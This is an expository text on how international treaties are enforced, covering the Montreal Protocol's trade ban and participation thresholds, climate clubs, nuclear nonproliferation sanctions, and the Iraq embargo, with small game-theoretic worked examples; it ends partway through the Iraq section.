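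The treaty had a minimum participation clause. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, it could enter into force on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. American industry used about a third of all CFCs, so without the United States almost every other consumer would have had to ratify. The consumption threshold made the largest consumers pivotal, which a simple count of states would not have done.

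Twenty-four countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. The OECD counted 163 ratifications ten years later, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified it.

Developing countries had a ten-year grace period if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person, and rich members could produce an extra 15 percent to supply them. China and India still did not join. A trade ban is a weak threat to a country that can make its own CFCs for a very large home market, and both expected to use far more refrigerators as they grew richer. In 1990 the members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the compliance costs of poorer ones. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that rich countries had paid in $2.27 billion by July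 2007.

### Why treaties without a penalty stay small

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, written before the trade ban had proved effective, Barrett (1994) examined what states could achieve without an outside enforcer. He used two models, one of them a repeated game in which the parties can renegotiate after a violation. In both, when many countries share the resource, a treaty achieves little more than no treaty would.

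A simple version with ten identical countries shows why. Each unit of pollution that any country removes gives each country a benefit of 1, and removing *a* units costs the country that does it a²/2. A country acting alone removes one unit, because a second would cost it more than it gains. In a treaty with *k* members, each member takes the others' benefits into account and removes *k* units.

If all ten countries join, each ends up with 50, compared with 9.5 if there is no treaty. But a member that leaves while the other nine carry on gets 81.5, because it benefits from their efforts while making little effort itself. A member still gains by leaving a treaty of four, where it gets 14 inside and 15.5 outside. The gain disappears only when three members remain, since a country then gets 11.5 either way. Those three together remove nine units, and the whole world removes 16, compared with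 100 under full cooperation. The limit is still three if there are a hundred countries. The remaining members do cut back when one leaves, but this hurts the deserter too little to keep it in the treaty.

### A tipping point

In 1997 Barrett added trade to the model. He found that a credible ban on trade with non-members, combined with a minimum participation clause, can sustain full cooperation. Members then never have to impose the ban, because every country joins.

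Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) reduce a later version of Barrett's argument to two payoffs, one for joining and one for staying out. Suppose there are again ten countries. Giving up CFCs costs a country 3 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. Each trading partner lost to the ban costs 0.5. Without the ban, joining gains a country 1 and costs it 3, so it is always better off by 2 if it stays out. With the ban, members lose their trade with outsiders and outsiders lose their trade with members.

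| Other countries already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 4.5 |

A country should join if it expects at least seven others to join, and stay out otherwise. The trade ban has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma with two stable outcomes: everyone joins and gets a payoff of 7, or nobody joins and everyone gets 0. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the same process in the refrigerant market, which shrank for non-members with each country that joined.

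The first countries to join would lose heavily if the rest did not follow. A minimum participation clause removes this risk. If the treaty takes effect only with eight members, a country that ratifies before then loses nothing, because neither the limits nor the ban apply yet. The eighth country to ratify gets 4 instead of 0, and any later one also does better by joining. Ratifying therefore never leaves a country worse off than staying out, whatever the others do.

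States do not always choose such a helpful threshold. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice's *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* models countries that choose the minimum participation clause before deciding whether to join. They agree to bind themselves even though they know they are tempted to free-ride, but the resulting treaty includes only some of them. For the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the Montreal members delayed the trade ban until 2033 and made it conditional on at least 70 ratifications. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* credits this design with making ratification worthwhile for every country. At least one proposed AI treaty borrows the idea of a participation threshold.

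Members must also be willing to carry out the ban, which lowers each member's payoff by 0.5 per outsider in the example. In 2008 Barrett explained this willingness by leakage, the movement of production to outsiders. If leakage through continued trade would reduce a member's benefit by 0.6, the member does better to cut the outsider off. Its manufacturers will probably press for the ban too, because they don't want to compete with a foreign rival that has paid nothing to convert. The nine punishers in the earlier example had no such motive to punish.

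### Climate clubs

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of rich countries, also had a minimum participation clause but no trade ban, and the United States stayed out. A member that exceeded its limit by 100 tons was supposed to cut an extra 130 tons in the next period. Barrett observed that the offender had to consent to its next limit, so it could demand a generous one and cancel the penalty. It could also fail to comply again.

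In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a club as a remedy. Its members would each keep a domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon went into each product, so customs officers would avoid the problem that defeated the last stage of Article 4. Nordhaus intended the tariff to bring countries into the club, and he calculated that duties based on carbon content would do little to increase membership.

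He tested the design on a model of the world economy with 15 regions. In one example, all the other rich countries belong to the club and the United States is deciding whether to join at a carbon price of $25 a ton. Joining leaves it $8.2 billion a year worse off with no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off with a 4 percent tariff. Most of that difference is revenue from the tariffs the United States would collect on imports from the remaining outsiders, and this revenue would shrink as they joined.

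Nordhaus then ran the model with four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from 0 to 10 percent.

| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all join | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Tariffs of about 2% bring in all or nearly all regions |
| $25 | 18% | Tariffs of about 2% bring in all or nearly all regions |
| $50 | 36% | Tariffs of 5% or more achieve over 90% of the possible gain |
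| $100 | 72% | Even 10% does not bring in every region |

Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. When Nordhaus started the model with the original Kyoto members already committed and no tariffs, the coalition fell apart every time. At a carbon price of $100, the club does badly because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of being shut out stays the same. Most regions then prefer to pay the tariff, which leaves few members to charge it, so the penalty is small as well.

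The model covers a single period. Nordhaus (2021), in *Climate Club Futures*, a working paper published later that year as *Dynamic climate clubs*, extended it to many periods and added technological change. In the extended model, tariffs and rapid progress in clean technology could together sustain deep emissions cuts, but neither could do so alone. With only tariffs, the cuts cost too much, and with only better technology, countries still left the effort to others.

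Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. He wanted governments to amend trade law to forbid retaliation, but someone would then have to enforce the amendment. In *Boon or Bane?*, Hagen and Schneider (2017) examined how trade sanctions affect the stability of environmental treaties. They later warned that a small club may provoke retaliatory tariffs because it has too little weight in world trade. The Montreal example has the same weakness, because when three of ten countries form a club, each member gives up seven trading partners and each outsider gives up only three.

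Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled an embargo on countries that stay out of a treaty. Their model has two groups of countries, which differ in how much fuel they want and how much pollution harms them. In some of their numerical cases, the embargo holds together a global treaty that would otherwise collapse. In others, it is unnecessary, has no effect or makes matters worse. Whether Barrett's 1997 result applies therefore depends on the countries involved.

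Economists also disagree about payments like those from the Multilateral Fund. Nordhaus left them out of his model because he thought they would make any club unstable. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the shares, two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80, and a new majority can overturn any new division in the same way. But Dutta and Mateen (2025) find that payments enlarge a climate club. In their model, the club has at most three members without payments, but includes half of all countries when members can pay non-members. If non-members can pay too, every country may join. The Montreal Protocol's members avoided much of the problem Nordhaus described by using the UN's existing scale of contributions to finance the fund and tying payments to the cost of compliance.

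### A danger line instead of a ban

If everyone knew that one more ton of CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, states might not need a trade ban, because fear of disaster would keep them from emitting more. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea in 2014. In groups of ten, each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought returned €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group's total fell below a threshold, each player lost €15. When the threshold was 150 chips, an equal share cost each player €6, and eight of the ten groups bought enough.

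The players did much worse when they did not know exactly where the line was. None of the ten groups avoided the loss when the line could be anywhere between 140 and 160, and four did when it was between 145 and 155. The payoffs explain much of this. With a range 20 chips wide, buying one more €1 chip cuts the risk by five percentage points, which is worth €0.75. Including the chip's €0.05 return, the buyer gets back €0.80, so the chip isn't worth buying. With a range ten chips wide, the buyer gets back €1.55, which makes it worth buying. A fairly small amount of uncertainty is enough to turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

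An early warning might help if scientists could locate the threshold more precisely as the world approached it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute over ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of what they had left.

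| What the players knew about the line | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 throughout | 42% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84–156 | 38% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108–132 | 61% |

The last group of players contributed significantly more after the warning. But the rise from 42 to 61 percent could be due to chance, since there were only ten groups in each condition. Eight of the ten groups also took a needless risk by stopping short of $132, the total that would have made them completely safe at an extra cost of about $2 per player.

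The experiments used small sums of money, but they help explain why a trade ban might work better than fear of the damage. Nobody knew of a precise level of CFCs that would cause disaster, but the ban had a fixed date and a known cost. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore cite the Montreal Protocol as a case in which states created the certainty that was missing from the environmental threat.

### Members that broke the rules

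Article 4 covers trade with countries outside the treaty. When a member breaks the treaty, a committee of ten members examines the case and reports to a meeting of all members, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of that member's privileges.

In 1995 Russia announced that it could not meet the phase-out deadline. Its economy had shrunk sharply since the end of the Soviet Union, and its factories could not afford to convert. The other members limited where Russia could export ozone-depleting chemicals and required regular reports, while international lenders offered money for the conversion. Ten donor countries later paid, through the World Bank, to close the Russian plants, which stopped making CFCs in 2000. Meanwhile, smugglers supplied a thriving black market in countries that had already ended production. The members treated Russia's violation mainly as a funding problem,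 which was reasonable because Russia had admitted it in advance and gained no lasting advantage.

The second case was secret. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although every country claimed to have stopped producing it. The following year, scientists using air samples from South Korea and Japan traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mostly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Investigators from a campaign group had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese government tightened inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

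The other members imposed no trade penalty on China. The violators were private factories, and Beijing had its own reasons to stop them once the evidence was public. Detection took about six years, but there was still time to respond because ozone depletion is slow and no factory could win a lasting advantage over other countries by making illegal foam. The same delay would be disastrous under a treaty meant to prevent a fast breakout.

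### The ban or the substitutes?

No member had to use the trade ban against a major holdout, so it is hard to tell whether the threat worked or was never needed. Duncan Brack concluded in a 1996 book on the treaty's trade rules that they had contributed significantly to attracting members. Barrett thought the threat had been enough to change states' behaviour, though he also called the starting conditions unusually favourable.

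Many governments had good reasons to act without any threat. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that the expected benefits exceeded the costs for most countries, and that for some influential states even acting alone made sense. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. In October 1986, almost a year before the treaty, the American chemical company DuPont said it could sell substitutes in volume within five years, given the right incentives. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the CFC market it closed.

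All this was less obvious in 1987, when American firms and households owned more than $128 billion worth of equipment that relied on CFCs. Industry expected substitutes to be expensive and slow to arrive. According to case studies the OECD cites, many American industries gave up CFCs faster or more cheaply than anyone had predicted. The members could then turn a 50 percent cut into a full phase-out.

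Substitutes for CFCs probably explain most of the depth of the cuts. They explain less well why countries with little industry of their own joined so quickly, or why CFC production did not move to places outside the treaty. The trade ban gave those countries a reason to join and closed members' markets to anyone who hoped to profit by staying out. China and India waited for funding, but a modest trade penalty was enough for most other countries because giving up CFCs turned out to be cheap. Nordhaus's results for a carbon price of $100 a ton suggest that a similar penalty would fail for a technology that was much more costly to give up.

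## Nuclear supplier controls and the threat of sanctions since 1974

A ban on nuclear weapons needs a heavier penalty than the Montreal Protocol's, because a country that gave up CFCs could buy a substitute, while a government that fears invasion has no substitute for a nuclear weapon except a powerful ally. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, contains no penalty. It recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which had all tested a weapon before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire one, and in return the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

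### From inspectors to the Security Council

Every NPT member without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check a state's records of uranium and plutonium against their own measurements, and leave seals and cameras so that nobody can move the material unnoticed between visits. They aim to discover within a month if a state has diverted 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, about enough for one bomb. For plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel, the target is three months, because the state would need time to extract it. These methods work for declared material, but a secret plant is much harder to find, and the IAEA has often relied on tips from its members' intelligence services.

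If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can suspend technical assistance and membership rights and call for the return of nuclear materials. It also reports the state to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions. The five governments that can veto sanctions are also the five that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons. A state can leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, whereas the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice.

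### What India's test changed

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Its plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India described the test as a peaceful explosion, and since it had never signed the NPT, it had not broken the treaty.

Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common rules for nuclear exports, and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Under the guidelines they published in 1978, a member sells listed nuclear items only to buyers that promise not to use them for explosives, accept inspectors and ask permission before reselling. Members also promised restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, since both can produce material for bombs. In 1992 they tightened the rules to require most buyers to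 open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. The NSG decides by consensus and has no penalty for a member that makes a forbidden sale.

The US Congress added its own penalties. A 1976 amendment by Senator Stuart Symington cut off American economic and military aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology without full safeguards. Senator John Glenn's 1977 amendment extended the cut-off to any non-nuclear state that exploded a nuclear device. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 barred American nuclear exports to countries that kept any of their nuclear facilities closed to inspectors. The president could waive these penalties but had to justify doing so, whereas before these laws a president could overlook a violation by doing nothing.

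The United States had thus chosen to do most of the punishing. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), the political scientist Nicholas Miller attributes this to a fear that one country's bomb would lead others to build their own. In 1963 American intelligence analysts thought that India probably would not respond to a Chinese bomb with one of its own. A year later, just after China's first test, they put the chances at better than even. Saunders, Coe and colleagues debated the book with Miller in *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), where Andrew Coe argued that it neglects the Soviet Union. He reasoned that if Washington let its friends have the bomb, Moscow would do the same for its own friends. Both would then lose influence over their allies without gaining an advantage over each other, so they had a common interest in stopping any other country from getting the bomb.

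### Counting the programmes that never began

Miller finds in his book that the sanctions the United States has imposed ended a weapons programme already under way in just three of 22 cases, about 14 percent. By this measure the policy looks like a failure, but Matthew Fuhrmann, another participant in the roundtable, compares the measure to judging a speed limit by the number of tickets the police write, which leaves out all the drivers who slowed down.

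A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose each of ten states would gain 2 from having a bomb. Under American sanctions, eight of them would lose 6, because they rely on American trade, aid and troops, and the other two would lose only 1. If all ten know this in advance, the eight never start a programme, while the other two go ahead and accept the sanctions. A researcher who counts imposed sanctions finds no successes in two attempts, although the threat stopped eight of the ten states. This bias is called a selection effect, and it arises because sanctions fall mostly on states that the threat has already failed to deter. If all ten had instead begun their programmes before anyone expected a penalty, the same sanctions would make eight give up, and the success rate would be 80 percent.

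*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the article in which Miller first published this argument, tests it on countries worldwide between 1950 and 2000. It combines a statistical analysis with an original list of American sanctions against proliferators and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The analysis tests whether states that depended more on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once Congress had made the threat of sanctions credible. In the book's version, dependence comes from trade, economic and military aid, and American troops in the country.

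Miller found that since the late 1970s, dependent states have been less likely to start a nuclear programme, and that only "insulated, inward-looking regimes" have pursued the bomb. The timing matters because a country with American troops on its soil also has less need for a bomb. If protection alone explained its restraint, it should have held back before the late 1970s as well. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only Iran and Iraq, which had few ties to the United States, began one after that.

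Sanctions can still work against a nuclear programme that is already under way if they surprise a government that has much to lose. In a doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) concluded from the cases of Taiwan and Pakistan that, for sanctions to work in such cases, the target must depend on the United States and have underestimated the likelihood of sanctions. Sanctions can also surprise a target by doing more damage than it expected, for instance because many countries join in when it had expected only the United States to act.

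General studies of sanctions have often left out the threats that worked. A well-known count by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott credited economic sanctions with 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. In most of the 115 cases, governments had carried out their threats. Pape, in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, accepted only five of the 40 successes, partly because military force had settled many of the others. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that the more successful attempts tend to end before sanctions are imposed, when the target gives in to the threat. Even a list of threats would miss most of the restraint that Miller describes, because under a standing law every state faces the threat of sanctions without any official having to state it.

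### Was it the American laws?

The NPT, the NSG and the American laws all appeared within eight years, so statistics cannot easily separate their effects. Fuhrmann suggested that Miller's dividing line at 1976 might reflect the influence of the NPT, which took effect in 1970. When Miller put NPT membership and dependence on the United States into the same model, both significantly reduced the odds that a country would pursue the bomb. But this model doesn't capture any effect the treaty had on countries that stayed outside it. Miller's better answer is that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, after the treaty took effect but before the American laws were passed. Six years is a short period, however, and several of these states had not ratified the treaty, so this shows only that the NPT was not enough to stop them.

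Julia Macdonald raised the same problem about the NSG. Miller replied that export controls cannot explain why programmes stopped appearing among America's friends in particular, since the Soviet Union, Japan and the main European suppliers also belonged to the group. This is a strong point in favour of sanctions as the explanation. Macdonald also noted that the book infers threatened governments' beliefs mostly from their behaviour, and Miller agreed that more evidence from their archives would help. A state might abstain for domestic reasons, or doubt a threat and comply anyway.

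The historian Jayita Sarkar was the most sceptical, arguing that the sanctions laws soothed critics in Congress but "in reality did little", because the United States was in economic decline and needed its allies' cooperation on other matters. European companies and governments were eager to sell nuclear technology to whoever wanted it. Miller pointed out that America's European allies had exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries before 1980, but that there are no clear cases of a European government doing so since. If he is right, the pressure on suppliers did work, but only after several years.

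Coe also doubted the book's conclusion that rewards achieve less than sanctions. Coe argued that France and Pakistan ignored American offers because both expected to receive the benefits whether or not they gave up the bomb. A reward gives a state no reason to comply if it will come regardless, and the same is true of a penalty. Miller denied making such a broad claim and agreed that a formal alliance, for example, might have changed Pakistan's mind.

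### Taiwan and South Korea

Both countries began their programmes before Congress passed its laws, and both depended on the United States for their defence. President Park Chung-hee started South Korea's programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions, and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials threatened to hold up finance for a power reactor and questioned the future of the alliance. South Korea cancelled the French purchase in early 1976.

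Taiwan had bought a Canadian research reactor of the same type as India's and was working on reprocessing. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 to stop. By 1987 it was secretly building another small reprocessing facility. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was an informant for Washington and left for the United States in January 1988. American officials then made Taiwan shut down the reactor and dismantle the facility.

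Taiwan's second attempt is hard to explain with Miller's theory, because the laws were by then ten years old and Taiwan still depended heavily on the United States. Macdonald offered two explanations for Taiwan's earlier persistence that also fit this episode. Taiwan's leaders may have thought they could hide the work, or they may have feared that the United States would abandon them whether or not they complied. They had reason to fear this, since the United States had broken off diplomatic relations in 1979 to recognise Beijing.

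Jacob (2023) also studied Taiwan, along with three other countries, and found that sanctions had at times played a significant part in ending nuclear programmes, either by depriving them of resources or by changing governments' motives for pursuing them. The United States could do both in Taiwan because it supplied Taiwan's arms and much of its reactor fuel.

### Pakistan and India

Pakistan began its programme in 1972, after losing a war with India. American pressure helped persuade France to abandon the sale of a reprocessing plant, but Pakistan was already building centrifuges to enrich uranium, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. In April 1979 the United States cut off aid under the Symington amendment. Eight months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a base for supporting the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress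 let President Ronald Reagan waive the penalty, and the United States agreed to give Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid over six years.

Pakistan still depended on American money as much as before, but punishing it would now have hurt American interests too much for the threat to be credible. Washington cut off aid again in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, but by then Pakistan could build a bomb. In 1998 India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, and the United States imposed sanctions on both. It lifted most of the remaining sanctions in 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in another Afghan war.

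The United States treated India inconsistently from the start. President Jimmy Carter used waivers to keep sending India reactor fuel after the 1978 act. Thirty years later, the United States persuaded the NSG to exempt India from the rule that buyers must open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards and to continue its voluntary halt to testing, but it kept its weapons and the facilities that made them.

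Such exemptions weaken the next threat more when they come sooner. Suppose sanctions cost a state 1 unit a year and its discount factor is 0.9. Permanent sanctions then have a present cost of 10. If they end after 34 years, the time between India's first test and its exemption, the cost is still 9.7. If they end after two years, as Pakistan's did in 1981, it is only 1.9. A government considering a weapons program would therefore find Pakistan's waiver far more encouraging than India's exemption, as long as it expected Washington to need its help just as urgently. It could not count on that, because Washington's need for Pakistan arose from the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which Pakistan had not planned.

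India's exemption probably did more damage among suppliers. It gave a state outside the NPT the nuclear trade that others had earned by renouncing nuclear weapons, and it made the group's rules look negotiable. China soon agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, which had no exemption, arguing that an earlier contract covered them.

Sarkar concludes from the waivers that the United States applied its policy selectively, country by country. Miller concedes that enforcement was uneven but emphasises how far American policy had moved since the years before 1964, when the United States considered helping France build its arsenal. Both descriptions are compatible with deterrence, because a state that Washington seldom needs has to take the threat of sanctions seriously even if Pakistan often escapes them.

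The United States has not had to sanction a partner's government for pursuing nuclear weapons since 1998, according to *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* (Highsmith, 2023). The threat may have deterred its partners, or few of them may have wanted the bomb. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, argues that the United States has become unable to offer meaningful relief to states that give up their programmes, citing US treatment of Iraq and North Korea (CNAS, 2019). States learn from waivers that they may escape punishment if they build a bomb, and from broken promises that they may be punished even if they don't. Both narrow the gap between q, the chance that a violator is punished, and r, the chance that a complying state is punished.

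### Reactors that tie their owners down

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries that did pursue them, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed. Most experts, by contrast, have regarded power reactors as a step towards a bomb, because a country that runs them has trained physicists, produces plutonium in its spent fuel and has an excuse to buy enrichment or reprocessing equipment.

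Miller's explanation is that reactors also make cheating riskier. They attract the attention of foreign intelligence services, which can watch the sites and infiltrate the supply chain, and they usually come with IAEA safeguards. They also make sanctions more damaging. According to a policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, the few countries that export power reactors all belong to the NSG, and the most common type runs on enriched uranium that owners usually import from a handful of suppliers. A country that loses its fuel supply may lose much of its electricity.

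In the single gamble, these effects can cancel out. Suppose a state without reactors has a 50 percent chance of building a bomb if it tries, and its expected gain is 1. With a 40 percent chance of detection, a penalty of 2.5 deters it. If reactors raise its chance of success to 100 percent, the expected gain doubles to 2. If they also raise the chance of detection to 80 percent, the penalty needed is still 2.5, and the threat of losing its fuel makes a penalty of that size easier to impose. Miller calls his evidence for these restraints preliminary. States that never wanted a bomb may also be more willing to rely on foreign fuel, which would make reactors look more restraining than they are.

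The penalty also depends on suppliers acting together, and the United States now supplies few of the reactors. Of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, American companies supplied four, while Russia and China together supplied nineteen, according to a count cited in *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter 2023). In 2014 the United States wanted Vietnam to give up uranium enrichment in a binding agreement, but had to settle for a statement of intent because Japan and Russia were willing to sell Vietnam reactors with fewer conditions. Both countries belonged to the NSG, but its rules set only a minimum standard, so a supplier that demands more can lose the sale to one that doesn't.

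### Violations that enforcers kept quiet

An enforcer that discovers a secret weapons programme may prefer to keep it secret. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, model this choice as a game between a possible violator, a neighbour that might copy it, and an enforcer with better intelligence than the neighbour. If the enforcer reveals the programme, it can put more pressure on the violator, but it may also start an arms race. Concealment is useful only if the neighbour would build a bomb after learning of the programme but not otherwise.

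Suppose the neighbour loses 1 if it builds a bomb unnecessarily and gains 2 if it builds one to match a rival's. If it hears nothing, it does better to hold back as long as it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to be complying. An enforcer can take advantage of that doubt by exposing violators it can force to stop and keeping quiet about those it can't. If the neighbour knew for certain how badly its rival wanted a bomb, it could work out whether the rival was complying, and concealment would achieve nothing.

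American conduct towards India in 1974 fits the model. Intelligence analysts expected India to build weapons in secret, and saw little that Washington could do about it. The State Department told its embassy in New Delhi to take a "low-key" tone with the press, and the United States granted India new aid and debt relief. Years later, officials reasoned in an internal review that uncertainty about India's weapons had allowed NPT members to "pretend nothing has happened". American officials also kept quiet about much of what they knew of South Africa's programme, partly because they feared that Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil and Israel would feel freer to follow. They pressed Argentina more openly. They doubted that pressure would work there either, but they thought that only Brazil might copy Argentina, and that even this was unlikely.

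Pakistan's case is harder to interpret. American officials estimated in 1983 that it could have a weapon by 1985 or 1986, and concluded in 1986 that it had reached that point. But the Reagan administration kept certifying to Congress that Pakistan did not possess one, because admitting the truth would have ended American aid to Pakistan. Carnegie and Carson find that officials also worried that other countries would follow Pakistan's example, but acknowledge that this was not the only motive. The laws were meant to stop the president from choosing whether to punish a violation, but he still decided whether one had occurred, and a more automatic penalty gave him more reason not to find one.

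Concealment also weakens deterrence. If a state convinces the enforcer that it will never back down, the enforcer may keep the violation secret instead of punishing it. Each hidden programme that comes to light makes neighbours less willing to treat the enforcer's silence as a sign of compliance. In the example, the neighbour builds a bomb once it believes the chance that its rival is complying is below two in three, even if it has heard nothing. Carnegie and Carson conclude that an enforcer that can keep secrets may prevent more proliferation in the short run, but that an inspectorate such as the IAEA, which they assume reports every violation it finds, is safer in the long run.

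## Iraq and Libya: disarmament under sanctions

Iraq did not depend on the United States, which therefore lacked the leverage it had over states that did. But Iraq sold oil and bought food all over the world, and in August 1990 the UN Security Council ordered every country to stop trading with it. Over the next thirteen years Iraq faced an embargo, inspections, air strikes and finally an invasion. No coalition has tried to enforce disarmament more completely. The embargo continued even after Iraq had disarmed.

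### The embargo and the inspectors

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the UN Security Council passed Resolution 661, which banned almost all trade with Iraq except in medicine and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. No member voted against it. The embargo cost some countries more than others. Turkey closed the pipeline that carried Iraqi oil to the Mediterranean and lost the transit fees, while the Council let Jordan go on buying Iraqi oil.

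Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, kept his army in Kuwait until an American-led coalition drove it out in February 1991. Pauly's chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors*, in *The Art of Coercion*, draws on captured tapes of the many meetings Saddam recorded. In October 1990 Saddam told a Soviet visitor that the American siege would go on whether he withdrew or not.

In April 1991 Security Council Resolution 687 made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and of relief from the embargo. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. A new UN body, UNSCOM, would inspect the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the IAEA would inspect the nuclear one. The Arms Control Association points out that the burden of proof lay on Iraq, which had to declare its weapons for inspectors to verify. Under paragraph 22, the ban on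 Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The resolution therefore combined a threat with an assurance of relief, which any permanent member of the Council could veto.

The inspectors soon discovered nuclear work they had missed before the war. Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium since the 1980s and, after invading Kuwait, had begun a crash programme to build a bomb within six months. By the time UNSCOM left in 1998, it had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and Iraq's main biological weapons plant. The IAEA had removed the last of the weapons-usable uranium in 1994.

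After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group spent over a year looking for remaining weapons. Its head, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war, as Kerr reported in *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. But Duelfer's team also concluded that Saddam wanted to escape sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons, a finding that Britain's Iraq Inquiry later quoted.

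### The human cost

Iraq had imported about 70 percent of its food, according to *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017), and the government began rationing at once. MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000) reported that national product per person fell from around $3,500 to under $700. It called the speed and extent of the social decline unprecedented in the modern world. In April 1995 the Council offered to let Iraq sell up to $1 billion of oil every ninety days to pay for food and medicine. Saddam did not accept until 1996.

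The number of children who died is still disputed. The most famous estimate, more than half a million deaths, came from a New York advocacy group in 1996. In an article posted by the Centre for Independent Studies (2015), the journalist Matt Welch traced it to two weak sources, a five-day survey in Baghdad and a claim by Iraq's Ministry of Health. A much larger survey in 1999 seemed to confirm that child mortality had roughly doubled, but later surveys found no such rise. Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that Saddam's government had manipulated the 1999 results. They called the doubling a "masterful fraud", according to LSE (2017), and found no evidence that child mortality was unusually high between 1991 and 2003.

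Their work discredits the largest estimates, but it does not show that the embargo was harmless. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, a 2025 study of many countries, found that sanctions on average damage health about as much as armed conflict does. That average does not establish the toll in Iraq.

The reported deaths also weakened the coalition. By the summer of 1995, China, France and Russia were pressing for sanctions relief on humanitarian grounds, and the CIA judged that the will to sustain the sanctions was dwindling. A government that cares little for its people can use their suffering, real or exaggerated, to divide the countries imposing sanctions.

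### Why Iraq hid its own disarmament

Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, ran the weapons programmes. In 1991 he advised Saddam to declare only what the UN already knew about. Iraq secretly destroyed most of the rest, along with the records that could have proved the destruction. Saddam's advisers expected the inspections to be short. They feared that a fuller confession would embarrass the governments defending Iraq at the UN and give the United States a pretext to attack.

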